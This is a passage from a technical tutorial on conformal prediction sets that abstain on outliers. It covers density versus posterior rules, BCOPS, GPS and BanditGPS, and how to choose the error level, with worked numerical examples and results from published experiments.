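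Later studies also found causes in how the models treat pixels. Serrà and colleagues (2020) showed that simple images, which compress to small files, tend to get high densities even from a model trained on different images. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) found that normalizing flows, a common type of density model, mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar across many kinds of images. Detection improved when they fitted the flow to features from a pretrained network instead of pixels.

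### A change of coordinates

Even the exact density can give the wrong order, because the order depends on how one records the input. Le Lan and Dinh make this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). If u = g(x) is another way of writing down the same input, and g is smooth and strictly increasing, the density of u is the density of x divided by the slope of g:

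p(u) = p(x) / g′(x)

Where g stretches the line, the density falls, and where g compresses it, the density rises.

Suppose one laboratory records class A as x and another records it as u = eˣ. For example, x could be the logarithm of a concentration and u the concentration itself. To get the density of u, we divide the density of x by the slope of eˣ, which is also eˣ. The result is proportional to exp(−x²/2 − x), which is highest at x = −1. At α = 0.05, the first laboratory gives label A to inputs with x between −1.96 and 1.96, and the second gives it to inputs with x between −3.65 and 1.65.

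Both laboratories have exact densities and 95% coverage, but they disagree about individual inputs. At x = −3, the first abstains and the second answers A. At x = 1.8, the first answers A and the second abstains. A third laboratory could record the share of class A that lies below x. Across class A, that share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every input has the same density and density can't rank inputs by how unusual they are.

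The Mahalanobis distance does not change when the features are rotated or their units change, but it can change under a nonlinear transformation such as eˣ. A ratio of two densities stays the same in both cases, because the transformation divides both densities by the same factor at each point. When the score is a single density, the choice of coordinates is an assumption about which inputs are unusual. In a neural network, the learned features serve as the coordinates, and the network is usually trained without outliers.

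### Rare spectra with familiar features

Learned features fail in a more basic way when a network computes the same features for an outlier as for a member of a known class. No score based on those features, including a density estimate, can then separate the two. A study of supernovae and similar events shows how often outliers come close to matching a known class in this way.

*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies transients, objects in the sky that suddenly brighten, by their spectra. A spectrum records an object's brightness at each wavelength. An ensemble of six networks reduces each spectrum to 192 features and assigns it to one of seven classes with 87% accuracy. As outliers, the researchers collected 289 spectra of 107 rare objects from 11 types that they had left out of the classifier's original training.

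They computed 16 scores for each spectrum and sorted them into four families. The softmax-based family includes the top probability and the entropy. The distance family includes several Mahalanobis distances and the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. The density family includes a Gaussian mixture, and a small hybrid family combines ideas from the others. They averaged the ranks of the scores within each family and set each threshold so that 1% of inliers exceeded it.

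| Scores | AUROC | Outliers detected, of 289 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-based (4) | 0.72 | 22 |
| Hybrid (2) | 0.80 | 26 |
| Density (4) | 0.88 | 80 |
| Distance (6) | 0.88 | 86 |
| All 16 combined | 0.95 | 99 |
| All 16 combined, after training on sample outliers | not given | 238 |

Distance and density scores found about four times as many outliers as the softmax-based scores, but still missed roughly 70% of outliers. Among single scores, the AUROC was 0.88 for the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class, 0.86 for the Gaussian mixture, 0.84 for nearest neighbours and 0.72 for the top softmax probability. The high miss rate is not obvious from an AUROC of 0.88. On these features, assuming one Gaussian per class worked as well as the more flexible estimates.

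The last two rows differ from the others because both used examples of outliers. Sasli and colleagues combined the 16 scores by training a set of decision trees to separate inliers from rare spectra. They divided the rare spectra into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. For the final row, they also retrained the networks on those four parts, pushing the features of these outliers away from the centre of every known class.

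In Sasli and colleagues' results, combining families of scores found only 13 more outliers than the distance family alone, although they stress the benefit of combining. Retraining the networks added another 139. The comparison does not show how many outliers a plain distance score would find with the new features.

The 238 detections are also weak evidence of how well the method detects kinds of outliers that nobody has seen before, since the training parts contained most of the types in the test part. Two types had only one spectrum each, so the training data could not include another example. The method detected one of them, a long gamma-ray burst, and missed the other, a type of active galaxy called a BL Lac object.

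The features failed for some types of object. After retraining, the method found 16 of 17 gamma-ray burst afterglows, whose features already lay far from the class centres, but only 5 of 11 blazars and 4 of 10 calcium-rich transients. Blazars are galaxies with a jet that points towards Earth. At the wavelengths in these spectra, their smooth blue light resembles that of cataclysmic variables, one of the seven known classes. Cataclysmic variables are stars that draw gas from a companion. The classifier labelled 10 of the 11 blazars as cataclysmic variables, with an average probability of 0.79. All six networks gave one blazar this label, and its features lay closer to the class centre than those of some real cataclysmic variables.

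Some of these spectra are debatable outliers because they come from objects closely related to classes the classifier was trained on. Novae are cataclysmic variables in eruption, and blazars belong to the same family as the active galaxies in the training set. These related objects make up 115 of the 289 spectra. The method detected 74% of them and 88% of the rest.

Sasli and colleagues also built prediction sets from the posteriors, with one threshold for all labels. At α = 0.10, 89% of inliers and 77.5% of outliers got exactly one label, so a single label was weak evidence that the spectrum belonged to a known class. At α = 0.05, the sets were larger, averaging 1.37 labels for inliers and 1.82 for outliers. At α = 0.20, 40% of outliers got an empty set.

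At α = 0.20, roughly 7 to 20% of inliers have an empty set, judging from the other figures. The prediction set omits the true label for about 20% of inliers, and an empty set always omits it, so at most 20% can have one. A nonempty set contains the most probable label, so it omits the true label only when the classifier's first choice is wrong. That happens for 13% of inliers, so at least 7% must have an empty set. The posterior rule therefore abstained on 40% of outliers and 7 to 20% of inliers, while the distance scores, without any training on outliers, flagged 30% of outliers and 1% of inliers.

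## Comparing each class with the inputs that arrive

The posterior rule does not account for how rare an input is, while the density rule leaves out how well the input fits the other classes. Guan and Tibshirani derive both rules from one optimization problem with an adjustable weight. Another choice of weight gives their own method, which compares each class with the unlabelled inputs that arrive after training.

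### One problem, three weights

Let |C(x)| be the number of labels in the prediction set at x, and let μ(x) be a positive weight that the user chooses. The problem is to minimize

∫ |C(x)| · μ(x) dx

while keeping coverage of at least 1 − α for every known class. The weight works like a price: including a label around x costs μ(x) per unit of length. The solution follows in three steps.

1. Each label in the set adds one to |C(x)|, so the integral is a sum with one term per label. Each coverage requirement also concerns only one label, so we can solve the problem separately for each class.
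2. For class y, we need the cheapest region that contains at least 1 − α of the class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with f = p(x|y) and g = μ(x), this region consists of the points where p(x|y) / μ(x) reaches a threshold.
3. The threshold t_y is the α-quantile of this ratio among the inputs of class y.

The prediction set is therefore

C(x) = {y : p(x|y) / μ(x) ≥ t_y}

| Weight μ(x) | Score of a label | Resulting rule |
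|---|---|---|
| Marginal density of the training data | Posterior divided by prior | Posterior sets |
| Constant | Class-conditional density | Density sets |
| Density of the arriving inputs | Class-conditional density divided by that density | BCOPS |

BCOPS stands for "balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets". With the training density as the weight, labelling empty space carries almost no penalty, so the posterior rule labels the outlier at x = 10. With a constant weight, the penalty is the same in empty space as in an equally large region full of inputs from another class. With the density of the arriving inputs as the weight, the penalty for a label is high wherever many of those inputs lie, whether they belong to another known class or to none.

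Using this last weight means minimizing the average set size over the inputs that arrive, which includes both correct and wrong labels. Coverage fixes the average number of correct labels, so minimizing the total minimizes the number of wrong ones, including any label given to an outlier.

In the two-curve example, suppose 20% of the arriving inputs are outliers from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the rest come equally from A and B. With exact densities and α = 0.05, BCOPS gives label A to inputs below 1.645 and label B to inputs between 2.34 and 6.89. It abstains on 99.9% of the outliers. Inliers get 0.960 labels on average, compared with 0.959 using posteriors and 0.971 using densities.

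### Features that do not separate the classes

The advantage over plain densities grows with the number of features. Guan and Tibshirani simulated two classes with ten features each. x₁ had mean 0 in class 1 and mean 3 in class 2, where it also varied less. The other nine followed a standard bell curve in both classes. The training data contained 500 inputs from each class. The new inputs included 500 from each class and 500 outliers that resembled class 1 except that x₂ had mean 3. All three methods used α = 0.05, and BCOPS and the posterior rule used random forests, which average many decision trees.

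| Rule | Outlier abstention rate | Accuracy on inliers | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the training density (posterior sets) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Density sets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| BCOPS | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Accuracy here is the share of inliers whose set contains the correct label and nothing else.

The density sets have low accuracy because of the nine features that the classes share. The density of class 1 falls as the sum of the ten squared features rises, and 95% of class 1 has a sum below 18.3. If an input from class 2 has x₁ = 3, that feature adds 9 to the sum, so the set includes label 1 when the squares of the other nine features add up to less than 9.3. Those squares add up to 9 on average, and about 59% of such inputs get label 1. If x₁ were the only feature, the limit on |x₁| would be 1.96, and none of these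 inputs would get label 1.

The shared features contribute the same factor to the numerator and denominator of a density ratio, so they cancel. The posterior depends only on x₁, and the BCOPS ratio only on x₁ and x₂. A cut-off at 1.645 on x₂ alone would keep 95% of each class and reject 91% of the outliers, so 84% is a good result for a method that has to find the relevant features itself.

Posterior sets abstain on 20% of the outliers, which is more than they would with exact posteriors. The outliers have the same distribution of x₁ as class 1, so an exact posterior rule would keep label 1 for 95% of them and abstain on at most 5%. The other abstentions must come from errors in the random forest's estimates.

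### The algorithm

BCOPS doesn't estimate any density. It trains an ordinary two-class classifier to tell the training inputs of class y from the new inputs. With n inputs of class y and m new inputs, the ideal odds for "class y" are

(n / m) · p(x|y) / p_new(x)

where p_new is the density of the arriving inputs. The factor n/m is the same for every x, so the classifier's output ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio, and calibration needs only the ranks. The algorithm has four steps.

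1. Split both the labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs at random into halves 1 and 2.
2. For each class y, train a classifier on half 1 to separate the class's training inputs from the new inputs. Train another on half 2.
3. Score each new input in half 1 with the classifier from half 2, and score the class y training inputs in half 1 with the same classifier. Do the reverse for half 2.
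4. Keep label y unless the new input's score ranks among the lowest α or so of the scores from its half.

Exchanging the halves protects the coverage guarantee. A classifier trained on a new input as an example of "new" would tend to give that input a low score for class y, even if the input belonged to the class. The scores of the held-out members of class y would not be lowered in this way, so the ranks would not be comparable. Because the scoring classifier was not trained on the new input or the held-out members, a new member of class y is exchangeable with the held-out ones.

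Coverage holds even if the classifier is poor, provided that the training labels are correct and the inputs in each class follow the same distribution as in training. Guan and Tibshirani also prove that if the classifier's estimates converge to the true ratio, the average set size approaches the smallest possible value as the data grow. They note that with many features, this convergence usually requires a parametric model whose assumptions roughly hold.

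BCOPS can fail completely with the wrong classifier. For example, logistic regression cannot separate outliers from a known class if they differ only in variance, because its boundary is linear and the two groups have the same mean.

### Unseen digits and new attacks

Guan and Tibshirani tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The 10,000 training images contained only the digits 0 to 5, while the 10,000 new images contained all ten digits. For each α between 0.01 and 0.99, they measured how often a set contained a wrong label, counting every label as wrong for the digits 6 to 9.

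On the unseen digits, BCOPS made the fewest such errors, followed by posterior sets and then density sets. Both BCOPS and posterior sets did better with random forests than with logistic regression. On the known digits, posterior sets did slightly better than BCOPS when both used the same type of classifier, and density sets again did much worse.

Posteriors detected unseen digits better than densities did. Guan and Tibshirani explain that the features that separate the known digits were also informative about the new ones. In their ten-feature simulation, the outliers differed from class 1 in a feature that did not help separate the classes, and posteriors did worse.

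Their other test used network connections from a 1999 contest in detecting computer attacks. The training data contained normal traffic and two common attacks, "smurf" and "neptune". About 3.5% of the new inputs were attacks of other kinds. The researchers set α at 0.0005, at which they estimated the method would abstain on 95% of these attacks.

| True type | Set contains only "normal" | Set contains only attacks | Empty set |
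|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48,635 | 0 | 29 |
| Known attacks | 0 | 193,858 | 113 |
| New attacks | 171 | 1 | 8,581 |

By these counts, BCOPS abstained on 98.0% of the new attacks (the paper's text gives 97.3%). It abstained on only 0.06% of the inliers, so about 98% of the inputs it abstained on were new attacks. An ordinary random forest labelled more than half of the new attacks as normal traffic.

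The conditions were favourable. The known classes were easy to tell apart, since the ordinary random forest labelled 99.999% of inliers correctly. Each known class had far more than the 1,999 held-out examples needed for an error level of 0.0005. Most importantly, the batch contained more than 8,700 new attacks, so the classifiers in each half had thousands to learn from.

### The cost of using new inputs

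BCOPS needs a batch of unlabelled inputs before it can classify anything, and it detects only the kinds of outlier that the batch contains. In the two-curve example, where the outliers in the batch lie around x = 10, an input at x = −10 gets the label A. The ratio p(x|A) / p_new(x) is 2.5 there, its maximum, because almost none of the inputs in the batch lie that far to the left. The density rule abstains at both x = −10 and x = 10. To detect a later group of outliers, BCOPS users have to collect a new batch and retrain.

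BCOPS detects outliers less often when they are rare in the batch. Suppose the outliers have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, so that they overlap with class B. With exact densities, BCOPS abstains on 58% of them when they make up 20% of the new inputs, but on only 34% when they make up 1%. Labelling rare outliers adds little to the average set size, so the optimal rule uses less of the allowed error to avoid labelling them. The density rule abstains on 52% in both cases.

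In practice the ratio also has to be estimated, and rare outliers provide few examples. If a batch of 1,000 inputs contains ten outliers, each half has about five. If it contains only one, the classifier that scores this outlier was trained on the other half, which contains no outliers.

A change in the known classes does more damage to BCOPS than to the density rule. For example, a single known class might have 1,000 independent features, each with standard deviation 1, and a new scanner might shift every feature by 0.1. These shifts add up to more than three standard deviations along one direction, which a classifier trained to separate old from new inputs can find. BCOPS with the exact ratio would then abstain on about 93% of the new inliers at α = 0.05, compared with about 8% for the density rule. Guan and Tibshirani list robustness to small changes of this kind as future work.

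The computation grows with the number of classes, because each class needs two classifiers, one for each half of the data. A thousand classes need 2,000 classifiers. The classifiers don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, and adding a class requires only one new pair.

### Learning each region directly

BCOPS estimates a ratio and then sets a threshold on it. Wang and Qiao (2023), in *Set-valued Classification with Out-of-distribution Detection for Many Classes*, instead learn the region of each class directly. Like BCOPS, their generalized prediction set (GPS) method aims to assign as few labels as possible to the new inputs while maintaining coverage of each class.

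For each class y, GPS fits a function f_y and keeps the label wherever f_y(x) ≥ 0. Ideally, it would minimize the share of new inputs that keep the label while letting at most a share α of the class lose it. These shares are hard to optimize because they change in jumps, so GPS replaces them with smoother penalties. The penalty is max(0, 1 + f_y(x)) for a new input and max(0, 1 − f_y(x)) for a member of the class. A member that loses the label has a penalty above 1, so if the average penalty over the members is at most α, at most a share α of them have lost it.

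With a Gaussian kernel, the function is a sum of bell-shaped bumps minus a constant:

f_y(x) = (bumps on members of class y) − (bumps on new inputs) − ρ

GPS also rewards a large ρ, which shrinks the region. Far from all the data, the bumps vanish and f_y approaches −ρ. GPS sets the final threshold by conformal calibration, and if this threshold is above −ρ, the prediction sets for distant inputs exclude y. GPS could therefore abstain at x = −10 even if no outliers had arrived there.

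An earlier version, *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (2022), compared GPS with other methods on two real datasets at α = 0.01. The first contained scanned digits from postal codes, with 0, 6, 8 and 9 as the known classes, and the second contained recordings of five speech sounds, with "sh" as the outlier. The table gives averages over 200 runs.

| Method | Abstention, digits | Inlier set size, digits | Abstention, speech | Inlier set size, speech |
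|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 3% | 2.69 | 25% | 2.33 |
| BCOPS with random forests | 47% | 1.47 | 68% | 1.84 |
| Binary support vector machine | 63% | 1.37 | 88% | 1.60 |
| GPS | 65% | 1.26 | 98% | 1.46 |
| GPS with feature selection | 72% | 1.15 | 96% | 1.41 |

Both datasets have 256 features, and the density sets did badly on them, as they did in the ten-feature simulation. The binary support vector machine separates training inputs from new ones, much as BCOPS does, but with kernels instead of decision trees. On the digits, the support vector machine came within two percentage points of GPS, so most of GPS's lead over BCOPS there probably comes from the type of classifier. On the speech sounds, learning the region directly seems to have added more.

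Feature selection gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and penalizes the sum of the weights, which pushes the weights of useless features to zero. Part of its advantage on the digits came from lower coverage. Averaged over the four digits, it missed 1.9% of true labels, compared with 1.0% for BCOPS and a target of 1%. This is probably because Wang and Qiao chose the tuning parameters on the same held-out examples they used to set the thresholds, so those examples were no longer quite exchangeable with the new inputs.

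GPS still needs a batch of new inputs, and the outliers in these tests came from the same classes as the outliers in that batch. On the digits, outliers also made up most of the new inputs. The 2022 experiments had only three or four known classes each, so they provide little evidence about performance with hundreds of classes. *Deep Generalized Prediction Set Classifier and Its Theoretical Guarantees*, a follow-up by Wang and Qiao, replaces the kernels with a neural network to handle larger datasets.

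### Learning as inputs arrive

A system that runs continuously can update its regions after every input instead of waiting for a batch. Wang and Qiao (2025) study such a system, BanditGPS, in *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback*. For each input, BanditGPS returns a prediction set and then picks one label, or an extra option for outliers. The only feedback is whether this choice was right, so a wrong choice does not reveal the true label.

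A neural network computes a value f_y(x) for each class, and the set contains every label with a value of at least zero. Training combines three penalties:

- one on the number of labels in the set;
- one on the highest f_y(x), because the set is empty only if this value is below zero;
- one on each class that loses its true members more often than α allows.

The outliers aren't known in advance, so the penalties on labels apply to every input. Only the coverage penalty favors keeping inliers in the region of their class.

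That penalty requires true labels, which BanditGPS estimates from the feedback. If the system picked label A with probability 0.25 and the choice was right, the input counts as four examples of A. Otherwise it counts as none. An input that belongs to A therefore counts as 0.25 · 4 = 1 example on average. The estimates are noisy when the system picks the true label with low probability, because a few inputs then count many times.

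The system picks label y with probability proportional to exp(f_y(x)), and the outlier option with probability proportional to exp(−max f_y(x)). If there are two classes and f_y(x) is −2 for both, it picks the outlier option 96% of the time.

BanditGPS can adapt to outliers that appear months after deployment, which BCOPS can do only after retraining. However, it needs some examples of a new kind of outlier before its regions can change, and someone has to check its choices. It also lacks the exact coverage guarantee of conformal calibration. Instead, Wang and Qiao prove that its regret, a measure of excess loss, shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T inputs, so a hundred times as many inputs reduce the bound by about a factor of ten.

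### Doing without new inputs

A single new input reveals almost nothing about the density of arriving inputs. For this case, Guan and Tibshirani suggest a weight that uses only the training data but never falls below a constant c:

μ(x) = max(p(x), c)

This gives the same score as the posterior rule where training inputs are dense. Where they are sparse, the weight is constant, so the score falls towards zero, as it does for densities. The paper offers this as an idea for future work and doesn't test it.

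The class-contrast score of Hechtlinger and colleagues, which subtracts λ times the densities of the other classes, turns out to be a similar compromise. Let S(x) be the sum of those densities and t the threshold. The condition p(x|y) − λ · S(x) ≥ t can be rearranged as

p(x|y) / (t/λ + S(x)) ≥ λ

This is the solution of the weighted problem with μ(x) = t/λ + S(x), a constant plus the densities of the other classes. The constant penalizes labels in empty space, and S(x) adds a penalty where other classes are dense. The score failed in the two-curve example for λ above about 4.1 because the threshold t was then negative, which made the penalty in empty space negative. Fixing a positive constant c and using p(x|y) / (c + S(x)) as the score would avoid this.

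The next table compares the rules on the two bell curves at α = 0.05, with exact densities.

| Rule | Inputs that get label B | Set at x = −10 | Set at x = 10 | Average set size for inliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Above 2.36 | {A} | {B} | 0.959 |
| BCOPS, with 20% outliers around 10 | 2.34 to 6.89 | {A} | empty | 0.960 |
| Training density, but at least c = 0.01 | 2.30 to 6.55 | empty | empty | 0.961 |
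| Class contrast, λ = 1 | 2.18 to 6.16 | empty | empty | 0.965 |
| Density | 2.04 to 5.96 | empty | empty | 0.971 |

With one feature, the compromises are attractive because they abstain on both sides and their sets are almost as small as those of the posterior rule. With many features, the constant c becomes hard to choose. In a class with 1,000 independent normal features, the logarithm of the density has a standard deviation of about 22, so the densities of two ordinary members can easily differ by a factor of a billion. If c is too high, the rule produces plain density sets again, and if it is too low, distant outliers still receive labels. Both scores also require density estimates, which BCOPS and GPS avoid.

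## Setting the error level: abstention against set size

After choosing the score, the user has to set the error level, α. Raising α raises every class's threshold, so each class's region shrinks. Some prediction sets lose labels, and some become empty. The sets are nested, so a label missing at α = 0.05 is also missing at α = 0.10.

An input's set therefore becomes empty when α reaches its largest p-value, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the input's credibility. In the two-curve example with exact densities, the p-value of a label is the share of its class that lies farther from the class centre than x does. At x = 1.8 the p-values are 0.072 for A and 0.028 for B, so the set is {A, B} when α is below 0.028, {A} from 0.028 up to 0.072, and empty from there upwards. At x = 7 the largest p-value is 0.0027, so the set is empty at all the usual levels, but a very cautious user who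 chose α = 0.001 would get {B}.

### What a change in α costs

An inlier that loses its true label gets either an empty set or a set that contains only wrong labels. If coverage is exactly 1 − α, then

α = share of inliers with an empty set + share of inliers with only wrong labels

Inlier abstention can therefore never exceed α, whatever the score. Nothing similar limits or guarantees abstention on outliers, which depends on where they lie.

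The next table uses density sets and outliers spread evenly between −10 and 14.

| α | Region of A | Region of B | Average set size | Inlier abstention | Outlier abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.58 to 2.58 | 1.42 to 6.58 | 1.067 | 0.5% | 62% |
| 0.05 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 0.971 | 2.9% | 67% |
| 0.10 | −1.645 to 1.645 | 2.355 to 5.645 | 0.909 | 9.1% | 73% |

The last row comes from four steps.

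1. A bell curve has 90% of its inputs within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, which gives the two regions.
2. An input from A keeps label A with probability 0.90. It gets label B if it lies above 2.355, which has probability 0.009. The average set size is the sum, 0.909, and by symmetry it is the same for inputs from B.
3. The regions do not overlap, so no set has two labels. The share of inliers with a label is then also 0.909, and the other 9.1% get an empty set.
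4. Each region is 3.29 units long, so together they cover 6.58 of the 24 units over which the outliers are spread. The classifier labels 27% of the outliers and abstains on 73%.

Raising α from 0.01 to 0.10 increases abstention by 11 percentage points on these outliers and by almost 9 on inliers. At α = 0.01, the classifier already abstains on practically all outliers with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so a higher α only increases abstention on inliers. For outliers with mean 6, abstention rises from 28% to 52% and then 64% as α increases.

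Wrong single labels do not simply become more or less common as α rises.

| α | Correct single label | Two labels | Empty set | Wrong single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.8% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 90.0% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.9% |

Most inputs that could mislead the classifier lie near x = 2. At α = 0.01 they get both labels, and at α = 0.10 many of them get none. Wrong single labels are most common at α = 0.0455, where the two regions just touch and every inlier near x = 2 gets exactly one label. A user worried about wrong single labels could therefore reasonably raise or lower α from 0.05, depending on whether a person can do more with two candidate labels or with none.

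### More classes, fewer empty sets

A set is empty only if the input lies outside every class's region, so each additional class gives an outlier another chance to get a label. If we add two more bell curves, centred at 8 and 12, the four regions at α = 0.05 together cover 15.7 of the 24 units. Abstention on the evenly spread outliers then falls from 67% to 35%, although no threshold has changed.

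With a thousand classes, even rare errors in each class's region add up. If each region wrongly included 0.2% of outliers, independently of the others, an outlier would get an empty set with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 14%. With two classes, the probability would be 99.6%. Real regions don't err independently, because an outlier that resembles one breed of dog probably resembles several. The wrong labels are then concentrated on fewer outliers, and more outliers get an empty set than if the errors were independent.

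The average set size is the sum of the inclusion rates of all the classes. For inliers, that is 1 − α for the true label plus the rates for the wrong labels. If each wrong label were included 0.2% of the time, the wrong labels would add 0.002 labels to the average set with two classes and about 2 with a thousand.

### The trade-off on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment of Hechtlinger and colleagues shows the effect of having many classes. At 50% coverage, their density sets contained 2.7 labels on average but left out the true label for half of the images. The sets were empty for 25.2% of all images, so another 24.8% got sets with only wrong labels.

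True labels contributed 0.5 to the average set size of 2.7, so wrong labels contributed 2.2. There were 999 wrong classes for each image, so each was included about 0.22% of the time on average. The average region therefore excluded 99.8% of the images from other classes, but the sets contained more than four wrong labels for every correct one.

The wrong labels must also have been unevenly distributed, with many on some images and none on others. If they had been assigned at random, with an average of 2.2 per image, about 11% of images would have had none. Half of those would also have lacked their true label, leaving about 5.5% of sets empty. The actual share of empty sets was almost five times as high.

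Yet the single best label from the same densities was correct for 72.1% of the images, and the top five labels included the correct one for 86.3%. The single best label was therefore right more often than the prediction sets, even though the sets averaged 2.7 labels per image. There are two reasons for this gap.

The user chooses the 50% coverage, so it doesn't measure how well the densities separate the classes. At α = 0.5, the rule removes the correct label from the least typical half of each class, even when an image fits no other class nearly as well. In the two-curve example, picking the label with the higher density is right for 97.7% of inliers, but the density sets still cover only 50%.

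The second reason explains the number of labels. Picking the best label compares the densities of different classes for the same image, while a threshold compares different images within one class. Blur may lower a cougar photograph's density under all 1,000 classes alike, so "cougar" can still rank first even if the photograph misses the cougar threshold. A very typical-looking photograph may pass the thresholds of several related classes. A lower α would raise the coverage of the density sets to 72.1%, but it would also add even more labels per image.

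A user could combine the two comparisons by taking the label with the highest density and abstaining if that density is below the label's own threshold. At α = 0.05, the prediction set omits the true label for at most 5% of images, so this rule would be right for at least 67.1% of images. It would also abstain on every outlier for which the full set is empty. It would lose the coverage guarantee, however, because it never returns a second label. Hechtlinger and colleagues did not test this combination.

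They did show the sets for the first 20 validation images at α = 0.7. Nine sets contained the correct label, nine were empty, and two contained only a wrong but related label ("ski" for a photograph of an alp and "sleeping bag" for a cradle). Raising α can remove the correct label before a wrong one. The set for a photograph of brain coral contained "brain coral" and "coral reef" at α = 0.8, only "coral reef" at 0.9, and no label at 0.95. Each class has its own threshold, and this image was more typical of coral reefs than of brain corals.

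### Faces from another collection

A second experiment by Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the effect of α when the inputs differ from the training data. They trained a small neural network to classify photographs of faces as male or female, using more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities from the CelebA dataset. The network was correct on 96.3% of held-out CelebA pictures, but only 57.7%, slightly better than guessing, on IMDB-Wiki, which has more than 500,000 pictures from a film database and Wikipedia. The faces in CelebA are aligned to a fixed position, while those in IMDB-Wiki vary much more in pose, and the researchers deliberately kept this difference.

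They then built density sets from the network's features. On CelebA, coverage was about 1 − α, about a fraction α of the sets were empty, and almost no labels were wrong. At α = 0.037, the sets would thus have covered about as many pictures as the ordinary network got right, and the classifier would have abstained on nearly all the rest instead of mislabeling them.

On IMDB-Wiki, the sets at a low α contained the correct label far more than 57.7% of the time, but many contained both labels. Raising α reduced the number of wrong labels but left many sets empty.

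Hechtlinger and colleagues regard this as a sensible result where the standard classifier fails. A user can indeed see from the many double or empty sets that something is wrong. But the comparison with 57.7% favors the prediction sets, because a set with both labels is always correct. A program that returned both labels for half of the pictures and tossed a coin for the rest would cover 75%. No choice of α can separate the classes if the features no longer distinguish them. The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply, because the pictures within each class have changed.

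### Choosing α from costs

The most direct way to choose α is to assign a loss to each outcome. Suppose that in the two-curve example the loss is 10 for a wrong single label, 0 for a correct one, and 1 for a set with two labels or none, because a person then has to look at the input. Any single label on an outlier is wrong. The table gives the average loss per input when the outliers are spread evenly between −10 and 14.

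| Share of outliers | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Of the three levels, α = 0.01 is best without outliers and α = 0.10 is best with 20% outliers. The conventional 0.05 is never the best because it produces the most wrong single labels among inliers and gains little on outliers. With 20% outliers, the best level overall is about 0.27, at which the classifier refers roughly 27% of inliers to a person. The best α therefore depends heavily on how many outliers there are and where they lie, which users seldom know in advance.

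*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, a study aimed at medical uses, recommends setting the penalty for abstaining from prior knowledge, such as the cost of asking an expert relative to the loss from a poor prediction. If that is hard to estimate, a user can train models with several penalties, plot how often each model answers against its average loss on the inputs it answers, and pick a point on the curve. A user can choose α the same way.

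### Capping false labels or setting an abstention target

Guan and Tibshirani suggest choosing α from its effect on outliers, which they measure by the outlier abstention rate and the false labelling rate, the share of outliers among all inputs that get a label. A user can choose the smallest α that keeps the false labelling rate below, say, 10%, or the smallest α at which the outlier abstention rate reaches a target.

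A third option leaves α alone and gives each input an outlier score. For each input, the user finds the smallest α at which its set is empty and looks up the outlier abstention rate at that level. Someone who wants to abstain on 95% of outliers then declines every input with a score of at most 95%. (Guan and Tibshirani state this rule the other way round, because they describe the abstention rate as falling when α rises. Since the sets shrink as α rises, the abstention rate can only rise or stay the same.)

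Neither rate can be counted directly, because nobody knows which of the new inputs are outliers. Guan and Tibshirani estimate them by subtraction. Let N be the number of new inputs and N₀ the number with empty sets. Let π_k be the share of class k among the new inputs, and g_k the share of class k that gets an empty set. Then

outlier abstention rate = (N₀ − N · Σ π_k · g_k) / (N · (1 − Σ π_k))

false labelling rate = (N − N₀ − N · Σ π_k · (1 − g_k)) / (N − N₀)

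The first formula takes the number of empty sets, subtracts those that inliers account for, and divides by the number of outliers. The second does the same subtraction for non-empty sets, but divides by the total number of non-empty sets.

The method estimates g_k from the labelled data. To estimate the shares π_k, it picks a region S_l for each known class l that is expected to contain no outliers. By default, S_l covers the 80% of class l with the highest ratio of class density to the density of the new inputs. If S_l contains no outliers, the share of new inputs in S_l equals the sum, over all known classes k, of π_k times the share of class k in S_l. With K known classes, this gives K equations for K unknowns.

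Suppose the two-curve example has 1,000 new inputs: 400 from A, 400 from B and 200 outliers with mean 8 and standard deviation 1. S_A runs from −1.28 to 1.28 and S_B from 2.72 to 5.28.

1. On average, 321 of the new inputs fall in S_A and 322 in S_B.
2. Each region contains 80% of its own class and 0.3% of the other. Solving the two equations gives about 400 inputs from A and 401 from B, which leaves 199 outliers.
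3. At α = 0.05, density sets are empty for about 219 inputs. The 801 estimated inliers account for 2.9% of their number, or 23.
4. The estimated outlier abstention rate is (219 − 23) / 199, or 98%, which is also the true rate. The estimated false labelling rate is 0.4%, compared with a true rate of 0.5%.

Guan and Tibshirani prove that the estimated class shares converge to the true ones under three assumptions. Each known class must have the same distribution as in training, although its share may change. The classes must be distinguishable, or the equations have no unique solution. Outliers must never fall into the regions S_l.

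The last assumption is the most doubtful, because nobody can check it without knowing the outliers. If the outliers in the example have mean 6 instead of 8, about a quarter of them fall into S_B, and the method counts them as members of B. It then finds 141 outliers instead of 200. The estimated abstention rate is 72% when the true rate is 52%, and the estimated false labelling rate is 4.6% when the true rate is 11%. Both errors make the classifier look better than it is. They arise when outliers resemble a known class, which is also when abstention is hardest.

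Even if every assumption holds, the estimated number of outliers in a batch of 1,000 is typically off by about 14 due to chance. This error hardly matters if there are 200 outliers, but it makes the estimate useless if there are only ten.

In Guan and Tibshirani's tests, the estimates followed the true rates reasonably well in the ten-feature simulation and on the unseen digits. For the network connections, the estimated abstention rate they used to choose α was only slightly too low. Accuracy on the known types of traffic was nearly perfect over a wide range of α, so they could not have used it to choose a value.

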